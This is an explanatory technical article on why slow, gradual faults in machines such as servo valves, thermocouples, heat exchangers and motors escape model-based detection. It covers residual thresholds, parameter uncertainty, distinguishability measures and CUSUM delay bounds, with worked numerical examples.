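# Slow faults that look like ordinary model error: why gradual degradation escapes detection, and what this implies for learned dynamics models

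## Slow faults, residuals and the normal band

Fault detection is the branch of control engineering concerned with noticing when a machine or process no longer behaves as it should. Aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and cars all carry fault monitors. Many of these compare sensor readings with a model's predictions and raise an alarm when the gap is large enough. This works well for sudden failures but much less well for changes over weeks or months, because every model is slightly wrong even about a healthy machine, and the effect of a slow fault can remain no larger than that ordinary error for a long time. Learned dynamics models face the same difficulty. These are usually neural networks that engineers fit to recorded data to predict a system's next state from its present state and action, and the system may continue to change after the fitting.

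### What counts as a fault

Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property" from acceptable behaviour. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), separates faults from failures, which permanently end a system's ability to do its job, and from disturbances, which are unknown inputs such as a gust of wind.

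Whether a change is "unpermitted" depends on a tolerance that somebody chose. A valve loses a little metal in its first hours of use, and nobody calls that a fault until the loss passes the tolerance. So a gradual change, or drift, often has no natural moment at which it becomes a fault, and any figure for how quickly a monitor detected it depends partly on a convention about when the fault began.

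Isermann classifies faults by how they develop over time. An abrupt fault is a step in which the property jumps to a new value and stays there. An intermittent fault comes and goes. An incipient fault starts near zero and grows slowly, like a drift. Carl, Tantawy and colleagues, in *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Fault Profiles Using Generalized Likelihood Ratio Tests* (2012), write each profile as a term added to the noise in a signal. The abrupt fault adds a constant A. The intermittent fault adds A multiplied by a variable that switches randomly between 0 and 1. The incipient fault adds B·n, where n is the number of samples since onset and B is the drift per sample.

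They then tried a detector on recordings from a NASA test bed for spacecraft power systems. It looked for steps and took the new level as its baseline after every alarm, so a ramp should have set off a string of alarms in the same direction. It correctly identified 29 of 37 abrupt faults but only 19 of 37 incipient ones. It detected most of the other 18 incipient faults but reported them as abrupt, because the slopes were shallow and the recordings too short to produce enough steps. When Carl and colleagues added a second detector that looked for a straight ramp, the system identified 34 of the 37 incipient faults.

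### Wear, creep and fouling

A hydraulic servo valve turns a small electric current into a large oil pressure, for example in an aircraft brake. *Oil Particle-Induced Erosion Wear on the Deflector Jet Servo Valve Prestage* (Liang, Yuan and Zhang, 2023) models a type in which a jet of oil strikes a metal wedge between two holes, and the pressure difference between the holes pushes the valve's main slide. Hard particles in the oil wear the wedge down. As it loses height, the pressure difference shrinks and the slide moves less, until a 40-milliampere command that once produced 21 megapascals of brake pressure produces 17.5. For oil at contamination level 7 on the GJB420B scale for aviation fluids, the simulation gives a life of 9,593 hours, a little over a year of continuous running. Real valves wear in this general way. *Numerical Prediction of Erosion Wear for Hydraulic Spool Valve* (Yuan,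 Yin and Guo, 2017) describes a valve whose metering edges, the sharp corners that cut off the flow, showed wear after a 200-hour life test.

Sensors also drift slowly. A thermocouple consists of two wires of different alloys joined at the tip, and its voltage depends on how the temperature varies along the wires. Heat gradually changes the metal. The University of Cambridge's *Drift* lists oxidation, contamination, grain growth and recrystallisation among the causes, and adds that a changed stretch of wire affects the reading only if the temperature varies along that stretch. In *Thermoelectric stability of dual-wall and conventional type K and N thermocouples*, Tucker, Edler and colleagues (2022) held conventional type N thermocouples, a common industrial kind, at 1,200 °C for 500 hours. The readings fell by 2.7 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 °C between instruments. That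 is an average drift of about 0.005 °C per hour, or less than two millionths of a degree between readings in a plant that logs the temperature every second.

Fouling is the build-up of deposits on a heat-transfer surface. The layer conducts poorly, so the exchanger moves less heat for the same temperature difference. In a working plant, fouling usually takes weeks or months to matter. *Canonical Variate Dissimilarity Analysis for Process Incipient Fault Detection* (Pilario and Cao, 2018) simulates a much faster version in a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. The heat-transfer coefficient is multiplied by exp(−0.001t), with t in minutes, which reduces it by about 6% in the first hour and by half in eleven and a half hours.

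The thermocouple fault differs from wear and fouling in a way that affects detection. Isermann calls a sensor offset an additive fault, because it adds the same amount to the signal whatever the machine is doing. Wear and fouling are multiplicative faults, because they change a parameter inside the process, so their effect scales with how hard the machine is working.

### From prediction to alarm

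A model-based monitor feeds the same commands to the real system and to a model of it, then subtracts the model's output from the measured output. The remainder is the residual. One of Isermann's examples is small enough to write out. An electric motor drives the valve that lets air out of an airliner's cabin, and a healthy motor obeys a simple voltage balance, so the monitor computes

r = U − R·I − k·ω

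where U is the measured voltage, I the current, ω the speed, R the resistance of the windings and k a magnetic constant of the motor. With perfect sensors and perfect values for R and k, the residual is zero. Suppose the voltage sensor acquires an offset of 0.2 volts. Then r is 0.2 volts all the time. Suppose instead that the resistance rises by ΔR. Then r equals ΔR·I, and the fault disappears from the residual whenever the motor draws no current.

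In practice a residual is never zero, as Fliss and Tagina note in *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012), because no model is perfect and measurements carry noise. A more honest general form has three terms:

r(t) = f(t) + m(t) + w(t)

Here f is the contribution of the fault, m the contribution of model error, and w the noise and passing disturbances. In Isermann's equations, a fault at a sensor enters f directly, while a fault at the input first passes through the process. The model-error term is the difference between the true process and the model, multiplied by the input, so it grows with the input even without a fault. If the model's gain is 2% too low, the residual of a healthy machine is 1 when its output is 50 and 2 when its output is 100.

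*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) distinguishes m from w in a similar way. It argues that intrinsic noise should not raise an alarm by itself, but that any diagnosis is unreliable when the model's training data doesn't cover the current operating conditions. Its method therefore rejects residuals from those conditions. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it may work less well for slow faults, because a machine that wears for long enough could end up in conditions unlike anything in the training data.

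Model error and noise together produce the normal band, the range of residuals that occurs in healthy operation. The threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm has to be higher than this band. Fliss and Tagina set the constant part of their threshold at four thirds of the largest residual in fault-free running with steady inputs. Pilario and Cao estimate the distribution of their test statistic from healthy data and set the threshold so that a chosen share of healthy values falls below it. With either method, a fault can add to the residual without causing an alarm as long as the total stays below the threshold.

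Lowering the alarm threshold would help detect slow faults, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The table shows this rate for the simplest case, in which the model has no error, the noise is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor tests each sample separately and raises an alarm for a deviation in either direction.

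| Threshold | False alarms per million samples | Average gap at one sample per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45,500 | 22 seconds |
| 3 | 2,700 | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 63 | 4.4 hours |
| 4.89 | 1 | 11.6 days |

Lowering the threshold from 4.89 to 3 lets the monitor detect much smaller faults, but it also causes a false alarm every six minutes. Model error worsens this trade-off. When a healthy machine runs in a regime where the model is off by 2, a threshold of 4.89 yields about 1,900 false alarms per million samples instead of one. Restoring the rate of one per million requires raising the threshold to about 6.75. In regimes where the model is accurate, a real fault can then grow correspondingly larger before the monitor detects it.

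Some monitors reduce this problem by raising the threshold when the inputs change and lowering it again when they settle. Fliss and Tagina tested this on a standard benchmark with three connected water tanks. Over about twenty tests, the moving threshold alone still produced 30% false alarms. Adding a second stage of fuzzy logic, which grades a residual by degrees rather than as good or bad, reduced this to 5%.

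Designers usually set the false-alarm rate first and accept whatever sensitivity remains. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) follows this order, using thresholds to fix the probability of a false alarm and then examining how often the test detects a fault of a given size. It measures that size in standard deviations of the noise, which makes sense because a half-degree offset that is obvious in a quiet sensor can be undetectable in a noisy one.

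The other common measure is detection delay, the time from the onset of a fault to the first alarm. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) reports it for a test bearing with three measurement channels, each monitored using a running average that gives recent readings more weight. One channel triggered an alarm 0.75 seconds after the fault occurred and another after 3.25 seconds. The third had already produced three false alarms while the bearing was healthy, the first of them 1.25 seconds into the recording, so the study classed its alarm as a false positive. Such delays are easy to interpret when the fault has a clear starting time. A drift starts from zero, so a long delay may mean that the monitor is poor or that the fault was still very small.

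### A drift of one thousandth per sample

Suppose a residual has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and no model error. The absence of model error makes a fault easier to detect. A bias then appears and grows by 0.001 per sample. The operator will accept one false alarm per million samples.

How slow this drift is in real time depends on the sampling rate. The bias grows as large as the noise in about 17 minutes with one reading per second, or six weeks with one reading per hour. The statistics are the same in both cases because they depend only on the change per sample relative to the noise.

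A single reading early in such a drift carries very little information about whether the system is faulty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the faulty distribution from the healthy one measures how much evidence of the fault a reading from the faulty system gives on average. The evidence from one reading is the logarithm of its probability density under the fault divided by its density under healthy operation, which is positive if the reading favours the fault and negative if it favours healthy operation. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over readings from the faulty system.

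For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a constant bias A, the log-likelihood ratio for a reading r is (A/σ²)(r − A/2). The detector of Carl and colleagues sums this quantity over successive samples, using an estimate in place of the unknown A. If A and σ are both 1, a reading of 2 scores +1.5 and a reading of 0 scores −0.5. Readings from the faulty system average 1, so their average score is 0.5. In general, the average score for a faulty system is A²/(2σ²).

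The divergence grows with the square of the bias, so a bias of 0.1 yields 0.005 per reading, a hundredth of what a bias of 1 yields. A monitor therefore needs a hundred times as many readings to collect the same evidence. In the drifting example, the divergence is 0.00005 at the tenth sample, 0.005 at the hundredth and 0.5 at the thousandth. Nearly all the evidence comes from the later part of the drift, and this largely determines how long detection takes.

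### Small, slow or compensated

The literature uses "incipient" inconsistently. *A review of data driven-based incipient fault diagnosis* (2016) describes incipient faults by their low amplitude, which noise and disturbances easily mask. *A survey and classification of incipient fault diagnosis approaches* (Safaeipour, Forouzanfar and Casavola, 2021) stresses their slow growth. Both descriptions fit early in a drift, which is probably why the two ideas get mixed up, but they lead to different expectations about what a monitor can do. For any evidence about slow faults, it helps to ask separately whether the fault was small, whether it was slow, and whether something compensated for it.

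A fault's size is measured against the normal band. If a sensor slips in its mount and then reads a tenth of a noise standard deviation too high, the fault is small but not slow, because the offset appeared all at once and will not grow. Averaging enough readings will reveal it, provided the model is accurate and the healthy baseline stays fixed.

A slow fault grows at a low rate, but it can still become very large. In the numerical example, the slowly growing bias starts out far smaller than the slipped sensor's and passes it at the hundredth sample. Slow faults are a particular problem for monitors that keep recomputing what is normal from recent data, because those data already contain most of the drift.

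Compensation by the control system can hide a fault that is neither small nor slow. Pilario and Cao mention compensation alongside noise, noting that an incipient fault may at first be small enough for the control system to accommodate. If a furnace were controlled using one of Tucker and colleagues' thermocouples, and the thermocouple drifted until it read 2.7 °C low, the controller would add heat until the reading was back on target. The furnace would then be 2.7 °C too hot, but the temperature record would show no error.

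## When a fault and an uncertain parameter produce the same residual

If a monitor's model is exact, averaging enough readings will reveal even a very small fault. But real models contain parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as the stiffness of the oil in a hydraulic cylinder. A wrong value shifts the residual by an amount that doesn't average away, so the monitor can only detect a fault that is too large to be explained by a plausible parameter error.

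### The smallest fault that one reading can reveal

Take a single reading with no noise. For small changes, the residual is roughly a sum of three effects:

r ≈ S_f·f + S_p·Δp + S_d·d

Here f is the size of the fault, Δp is the difference between the true parameter and the value in the model, and d is a disturbance. Each S is a sensitivity, meaning the change in the residual per unit change in that quantity. Engineers don't know Δp or d, but they can usually put limits on them. The largest effect the two can have together is

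M = |S_p|·Δp_max + |S_d|·d_max

so a healthy machine can produce any residual between −M and M. If several parameters are uncertain, each adds its own term. Dallabona, Blanke and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems*, give a condition of this form for safely detecting a fault from one sample:

|S_f|·|f| > M

The smallest detectable fault is then M divided by |S_f|.

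This ensures only that the residual isn't zero, because parameter error and disturbance can't fully cancel the fault. A threshold that never causes a false alarm has to be at least M, so a fault with an effect of 1.5M can go undetected if model error in the opposite direction reduces the residual to 0.5M. An alarm is certain only when the fault's effect exceeds 2M. Below that, detection depends on which way the model is wrong.

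Dallabona and colleagues studied the hydraulic cylinders that change the angle, or pitch, of a wind turbine's blades. Defects in pitch systems cause up to 20% of turbine downtime. One residual compares the oil flowing into and out of the chamber on the rod side of the piston with the change in that chamber's volume and pressure. An external leak shifts this residual by exactly the leak's flow, so |S_f| is 1.

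Two parameters in the balance are uncertain. The bulk modulus, which measures how strongly the oil resists compression, is 700 megapascals, give or take 40%. The flow coefficient of a check valve, a one-way valve that returns oil to the supply, is uncertain by 10%. Dallabona and colleagues combine these uncertainties into a single bound, φ·√(δ₁² + δ₂²), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the limits on the two parameter errors and φ is a limit on the residual's combined sensitivity to them. The bound is useful only after rescaling the parameters, because in standard units the bulk modulus is in the hundreds of millions and the flow coefficient is in the hundred-millionths.

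Suppose the chamber holds its full 12 litres and its pressure is changing by 10 bar per second. With the study's values, a 40% error in the bulk modulus shifts the residual by about 0.4 litres per minute. If the piston is also moving at 10 centimetres per second and pushing 54 litres per minute through the check valve, a 10% error in the valve coefficient adds another 5.4. The two errors total 5.8 litres per minute, so the leak must exceed 5.8 to meet the condition and 11.6 to make an alarm certain.

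Both effects disappear when the pressure is steady and the check valve is shut, so a much smaller leak could show up then. But a fixed threshold has to allow for the effects when they are largest, which is why Dallabona and colleagues warn that such bounds can be conservative even when the parameter limits are realistic.

### When the fault changes the uncertain parameter

Contaminated oil is a harder case because contamination changes the bulk modulus itself. The residual is then S·(Δp + f), where the sensitivity S is the same for the parameter error Δp and the fault f. S cancels out of the detection condition, leaving |f| > Δp_max, or |f| > 2Δp_max to guarantee an alarm, so a more precise sensor or more vigorous cylinder movement doesn't help. If degradation lowers the bulk modulus by 30%, the new value is still within the model's range for healthy oil.

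The same study classes oil degradation as detectable, but its structural analysis only checks whether the model has more equations than unknowns, and it assumes the healthy bulk modulus is known. Increased friction in the cylinder is undetectable even by this test. Friction appears only in the force equation, which also contains the unknown load on the blade, so a change in load could explain any apparent rise in friction. A load sensor would make the friction fault detectable, but engineers couldn't then tell it from a fault in the sensor.

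Ding, Li and Liu (2022), in *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems*, describe fault detection as essentially the problem of telling faults from uncertainties. They say that efficiently detecting faults that change parameters is still an open problem after decades of research, particularly when the model is uncertain.

For example, a small electric motor might have a nominal gain (the speed it reaches per volt) of 100 rpm per volt, which the manufacturer guarantees to within 5%. Wear lowers the gain. A monitor that must never raise a false alarm can report a fault only when the gain falls below 95 rpm per volt. The table applies this limit to three motors that were healthy when new.

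| Gain when new (rpm per volt) | Gain after 4% wear | Wear needed to reach 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 91.2 | none |
| 100 | 96.0 | 5% |
| 105 | 100.8 | 9.5% |

A nominal motor with 4% wear has a gain of 96, which is higher than that of a new motor at the bottom of the tolerance, so no threshold can flag the worn motor without also flagging the new one. The motor that started at 105 is closer to nominal after 4% wear than it was when new, and it has to lose 9.5% of its gain before an alarm is certain. This is the factor of two from the earlier condition, slightly reduced because wear takes a percentage of the starting gain. More readings would measure the present gain more precisely, but they wouldn't show the starting gain.

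The worst case may be too strict a standard, since few healthy motors are that extreme. *Robust Model-Based Fault Detection Using Monte-Carlo Methods and Highest Density Regions* (Mardt and Thielecke, 2021) replaces fixed limits with probability distributions. The method draws many random values for the parameters and measurements, computes a residual for each draw, and rejects the healthy model only if a residual of zero would be unlikely enough. If engineers know only the range of a parameter, they can treat every value in it as equally likely.

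That assumption doesn't help much with the motor. An alarm set at a gain of 96 would flag one healthy motor in ten and only half of the motors with 4% wear. Because a healthy motor's gain doesn't change, the healthy motors that set off the alarm would do so at every test.

A record of the motor's own starting gain solves the problem. Suppose a technician measures the gain at installation as 103, to within 0.5%. If wear then lowers it by 4%, it falls to 98.9. That would look healthy in a motor with no recorded history, but it is far below 102.5, the lowest starting gain the measurement allows. The comparison still assumes that nothing harmless changes the gain, and temperature often changes how healthy machines behave, for example by altering friction in robot joints.

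The record also has to stay unchanged. Mardt and Thielecke note that old parameter estimates may need updating during a system's life, but here an update would replace the starting gain with the gain after wear.

### Measuring how well the data separate two explanations

The worst-case condition leaves out noise and gives only a yes or no answer. *A method for quantitative fault diagnosability analysis of stochastic linear descriptor models* (Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander, 2013) defines a graded measure called distinguishability, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

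They take a window of n successive samples and eliminate the unknown internal states from the model's equations. What remains is a set of residuals that depends only on faults and noise. Suppose fault i follows a given course θ over the window, for example staying constant at 1. The residuals then have a particular probability distribution, p_i(θ). A different explanation j, whose size and course are unknown, could produce any distribution in a whole set Z_j. The distinguishability of i from j is

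D_ij(θ) = the minimum of K(p_i(θ) ‖ p) over all p in Z_j

where K is the divergence. Taking the minimum means finding the version of j that best imitates the fault. D_ij is the evidence that the window gives, on average, against even that version. For plain detection, the alternative is a healthy system, which has only one distribution.

A divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so if D_ij is zero, some version of j produces data with the same distribution as the fault, and no analysis of those n samples can tell them apart. If D_ij is above zero, the two can be separated in principle, but a value close to zero means the evidence is weak.

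For a single residual with Gaussian noise, this is λ²/(2σ²), as for a constant bias, but λ is now the shift the fault causes. It therefore also grows with the square of the fault's size. The value for the whole model also limits the shift-to-noise ratio, λ/σ, that any linear residual can achieve, so engineers can check whether a fault is too small to detect before they design a monitor for it.

Eriksson (2013), in *Diagnosability analysis and FDI system design for uncertain systems*, analyzes a mass on a spring with two position sensors. For a constant fault of size 1 in the control signal, distinguishability from healthy operation is 0 with two samples, 0.16 with three and 4.21 with six. Two samples determine only the mass's position and velocity, and a third is needed to reveal an unexpected acceleration. A fault that is indistinguishable from healthy operation in a short window can therefore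 become distinguishable in a longer one.

The distinguishability between the control fault and a change in rolling resistance is zero with two, three and six samples. The model represents both as the same extra force on the mass, so a longer window can't separate them.

How a fault changes over time also matters. *Quantitative Fault Diagnosability Performance of Linear Dynamic Descriptor Models* (Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk, 2011) compares three fault time courses in a model of a direct-current motor, using windows of five samples. It scales the faults so that each has about the same sum of squared values.

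| Fault | Constant | Ramp | Step partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance in the input voltage | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Offset in the speed sensor | 0.55 | 1.09 | 1.23 |

The ramp is harder to detect than the step for the sensor but easier for the voltage, so gradual onset doesn't always make a fault of the same overall size harder to detect. But these ramps reach full size within five samples, so the comparison provides little evidence about a drift that takes months.

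Åslund, Frisk and Jung (2019) proved in *Asymptotic behavior of a fault diagnosis performance measure for linear systems* that the distinguishability of a constant fault approaches a straight line as the window grows. The slope is a property of the system and measures how much evidence each further sample adds.

This result needs care when parameters are uncertain, because the models in these papers represent uncertainty as random noise that is independent from one sample to the next. Such noise averages out over a long window, but a fixed error in a motor's gain does not. A proper analysis of the motor has to include the gain error as the competing explanation j, with a limit of 5% either way.

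Suppose the motor runs at 10 volts, its speed readings have a noise of 20 rpm, and its true starting gain was exactly 100. If the monitor has a record of that gain, 4% wear lowers the speed by 40 rpm and gives a distinguishability of 2 per reading. Without the record, the distinguishability is zero, because a healthy motor with a gain of 96 would produce the same data. At 7% wear, the nearest healthy motor runs 20 rpm faster, so the distinguishability is 0.5 per reading without the record, compared with 6.1 with it. A thousand readings would multiply each figure by a thousand, so the distinguishability at 4% wear would remain zero without the record.

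### Making the two causes respond differently

Two causes that look identical in one operating condition may look different in another. Suppose the motor's wear adds dry friction that slows it by 40 rpm at any speed, instead of lowering its gain. At 10 volts the worn motor turns at 960 rpm, and so does a healthy motor with a gain 4% below nominal. At 2 volts the worn motor turns at 160 rpm and the healthy one at 192 rpm. A monitor with data from both voltages can tell the two apart without a record of the starting gain. If wear lowers the gain itself, the two motors match at every voltage, so these data can't distinguish them.

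Ordinary operation sometimes supplies enough variety. Eriksson calculated fault distinguishability for a truck's diesel engine at many operating points from a standard test cycle. A leak after the compressor became easier to detect as the pressure there rose. Detecting this leak was much easier than telling it apart from a leak after the throttle or a fault in the airflow sensor. An engine that spent most of its time at low pressure would provide little evidence of the leak, however long it ran.

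More sensors can also help. Willersrud, Blanke and Imsland (2015), in *Incident detection and isolation in drilling using analytical redundancy relations*, used data from a 1,400-metre test loop that imitates an oil well. They computed several residuals and identified each incident by the direction in which it shifted them together. Pressure sensors down the well let them tell individual incidents apart. With only surface sensors, they still detected all the serious incidents but could only assign them to groups.

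When ordinary operation and the existing sensors aren't enough, engineers can inject a test signal. Nikoukhah, Campbell and Delebecque, in *Auxiliary signal design for failure detection in uncertain systems*, call this an auxiliary signal, an input that makes it easier to identify which model a system is following. *The Design of Auxiliary Signals for Robust Active Failure Detection* gives the example of a driver who taps the brakes lightly to check that they work, since a brake failure may not be noticeable until the brakes are used.

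*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) defines a fault's detectability as a Kullback-Leibler divergence that depends on the control input, so a robot's movements can make the same fault easier or harder to detect.

A stricter standard requires an input signal that guarantees a correct diagnosis. Nikoukhah and Campbell, in *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection in Uncertain Sampled-Data Systems*, call a signal "proper" if no behaviour of the healthy system under that signal could also come from the failed one. This is the 2M condition again, except that the designer can now choose the input that determines the sensitivities.

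For an incipient fault, the healthy and failed models are almost the same. The designer models the fault as a small shift δ in one parameter of the healthy model, then works out how the best test signal changes as δ approaches zero.

Suppose the motor's starting gain is on record and its speed readings have an error of at most 5 rpm. If wear lowers the gain by δ rpm per volt, it lowers the speed in a test at u volts by δ·u. The ranges of possible healthy and worn readings stop overlapping when δ·u exceeds 10 rpm, so the test needs more than 10/δ volts. That threshold is 2.5 volts for 4% wear, 10 volts for 1% and 100 volts for 0.1%, and it grows without limit as the wear approaches zero.

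The limit still helps the designer choose the shape of the test signal. For small δ, the difference between the healthy and drifted outputs is roughly δ times the output's sensitivity to the parameter. If the errors have fixed bounds that don't depend on the input, the input that produces the largest difference for a given amount of energy has the same shape for every small δ, and only its amplitude has to change. For a lightly damped mass on a spring whose stiffness is drifting, the response changes most near the resonant frequency, so most of the test energy should go there. The designer can find this shape once, without knowing how far the drift has gone, and then use the largest amplitude the machine tolerates.

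A larger amplitude helps only against errors that don't grow with the signal. If the motor's starting gain is uncertain by 5%, doubling the test voltage doubles the effects of both the wear and the uncertainty, so no voltage gives a proper signal for 4% wear.

Probing also disturbs the machine. Even a light tap on the brakes slows the car, and a strong test signal can push a process away from its target or add to the wear it is meant to detect. Mardt and Thielecke note that identifying parameters accurately usually requires dedicated input signals in several operating states, which takes great effort and is often infeasible during maintenance. Smaller drifts require stronger signals, with the amplitude growing in proportion to 1/δ. If the noise averages out, a weaker signal can provide the same evidence over a longer test, but halving the amplitude makes the test four times as long, and the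 machine may be out of normal service throughout.

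## How long a drift takes to detect in theory

Distinguishability measures the evidence in a window of fixed length, but a monitor in service has to decide after every new reading whether to raise an alarm. The longer it runs, the more likely noise alone is to cause a false alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection and have worked out the shortest possible detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. If the noise is independent between readings, a test can detect even a very slow drift before its size exceeds that of the noise. If the residual wanders even without a fault, the delay can be many times longer.

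### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, gives every reading a score and keeps a running total. The score is the log-likelihood ratio, the measure of evidence described earlier. On a healthy machine the scores average less than zero, so the total would sink without limit if the test didn't reset it to zero whenever it became negative. After a fault the average score is positive, and the total climbs until it reaches a threshold and sets off the alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, write the update as

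W_n = max(W_{n−1} + ℓ_n, 0)

where W_n is the total after n readings and ℓ_n is the score of the latest one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the test is looking for a bias of 0.5, the score is 0.5·(r − 0.25), so a reading counts towards a fault only if it is above 0.25.

In their example, a bias of 0.1 standard deviations began at sample 500 and was invisible in a plot of the readings. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at sample 112.

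The 60-sample delay was lucky. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) gives the average delay of a CUSUM that observes a signal continuously:

average delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

Here μ is the bias in standard deviations and h is the threshold. With a bias of 0.1 and a threshold of 2, detection takes about 230 samples on average.

For a fault that appears as a step, the shortest possible delay is about

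|log α| / D

where α is the false-alarm rate per sample, log is the natural logarithm and D is the divergence per sample. This follows from how the total grows. A threshold of |log α| is high enough to keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, and after the fault the total rises by D per reading on average. The delay is an average over the noise, for the least favourable moment of onset, and the formula becomes exact only as α approaches zero.

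At one false alarm per million samples, |log α| is 13.8. A step of one standard deviation has a divergence of 0.5, so detecting it takes about 28 samples. Detecting a step of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 2,800.

A threshold on single readings does much worse, because it ignores all earlier readings. A threshold for upward changes only must be set at 4.75 standard deviations to cause one false alarm per million samples. (The earlier figure of 4.89 was for deviations in either direction.) After a step of 1 standard deviation, noise must add another 3.75 for a reading to cross the threshold, which happens about once in 11,000 samples.

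### When the fault keeps growing

The step formula assumes that every reading after the onset carries the same amount of evidence, whereas in a drift the later readings carry more. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, handle this with a growth function g(n), the divergence accumulated over the first n readings after onset. They prove that, as false alarms become very rare, no test can have a worst-case average delay shorter than about

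g⁻¹(|log α|)

This is the number of readings at which the accumulated divergence reaches |log α|. For a step change, g(n) = D·n, which gives the earlier formula.

A modified CUSUM achieves this delay. The expected size of a drift depends on when it began, so a reading has a different score for each possible onset, and one running total isn't enough. The modified test computes a separate total for every onset within a window of recent readings, which must be longer than the expected delay. In one of the paper's examples, the second sample is the most likely onset after readings of 1 and 0, but a third reading of 10 makes the first sample the most likely. If engineers know only a range for the growth rate, the test can use whichever rate fits the readings best, and the delay stays the same to a first approximation.

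For a bias that grows by c per sample, the calculation is short. At the i-th sample the bias is c·i, so the divergence there is c²i²/(2σ²). The squares from 1 to n add up to about n³/3, which gives

g(n) ≈ c²n³/(6σ²)

Setting this equal to |log α| and solving for n gives

n ≈ (6σ²·|log α|/c²)^(1/3)

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, found the same cube root for sensors whose readings begin to rise or fall at a steady rate.

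For the earlier drift of 0.001 per sample, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and one false alarm per million samples, the formula gives a detection delay of about 440 samples. By then the bias is only 0.44 standard deviations. The delay is just over seven minutes at one reading per second, or 18 days at one reading per hour. Half of the evidence comes from the last fifth of that time.

A single-sample threshold of 4.75 takes nearly 2,000 samples to detect the same drift, more than four times the formula's delay. For a step of one standard deviation, the single-sample threshold takes about 400 times as long as a CUSUM, because the step stays the same size and the alarm depends on a rare burst of noise. The ratio is smaller for a drift because the drift eventually becomes large enough for even a crude test to detect.

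More sensors shorten the delay, but less than proportionally. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the squared ratios of drift to noise add up across the affected sensors, and the delay depends on the cube root of their sum. If four sensors drift at the same rate with independent noise, and engineers know which four, the delay falls from 440 samples to about 275.

The way a fault grows also determines how much a stricter false-alarm limit delays detection. Going from one false alarm per thousand samples to one per million doubles |log α|, which doubles the delay for a step but adds only 26% for a steady drift. Liang and colleagues also simulate an exponentially growing fault, whose mean starts at a thousandth of the noise standard deviation and grows by 49% per sample. Their formula gives a delay of 20.6 samples for this fault at the looser limit and 21.4 at the stricter one.

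A fault whose effect fades is much harder to detect. If a shift starts at one standard deviation and shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.2), falling to 0.4 by the hundredth sample, detection takes about 110 samples instead of the 28 needed for a constant shift. If the evidence per reading shrinks as fast as 1/n, the total grows only as the logarithm of n, and Liang and colleagues warn that tests then perform extremely poorly. A controller that gradually compensates for a fault could produce a fading residual like this.

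### Control charts under a steady drift

Factories have long used versions of these tests, called control charts. Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm. The run lengths for steady drifts are calculated for independent Gaussian noise, so they can be used to check the cube-root formula.

Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reprints figures that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* does the same for charts that use an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running average that gives recent readings more weight. The table shows three of these charts, each with a false alarm about every 1,730 samples. The EWMA chart gives the newest reading a weight of 0.035. The last column applies the cube-root formula to the same false-alarm rate.

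| Drift per sample, in standard deviations | CUSUM for a bias of 0.5 | CUSUM for a bias of 1.5 | EWMA | Cube-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 470 | 317 | 564 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 355 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 76.5 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

A CUSUM designed for small biases detects slow drifts sooner than one designed for large biases, but it detects fast drifts later. An engineer who doesn't know how fast a machine will wear therefore has to accept slower detection of one or the other, although the differences in this table are fairly modest.

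For slow drifts, the formula's delays are more than 50% longer than those of the better charts. The formula gives the shortest possible delay only in the limit of extremely rare false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,730 samples, |log α| is 7.5, while the CUSUM for a bias of 0.5 needs a threshold of only 4.8 on the same scale. The earlier figure of 440 samples is therefore probably somewhat too high too, though the error shrinks as false alarms become rarer. The formula is more reliable for predicting how the delay changes with the rate of drift. It predicts that a drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, and the charts in the table take about 3.9 to 4.6 times as long when the drift slows from 0.01 to 0.001.

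This pattern no longer holds when the delay approaches the interval between false alarms. Knoth also reprints Gan's 1991 results for three EWMA charts that average one false alarm every 500 samples. At a drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per sample, the charts raise an alarm after 424 to 482 samples on average, not much sooner than on a healthy machine. By then the bias is less than 0.05 standard deviations. The formula gives a delay of about 1,550 samples, during which such a chart would raise about three false alarms. To detect a drift this slow, the monitor needs a false-alarm interval much longer than the time it takes for evidence of the drift to build up.

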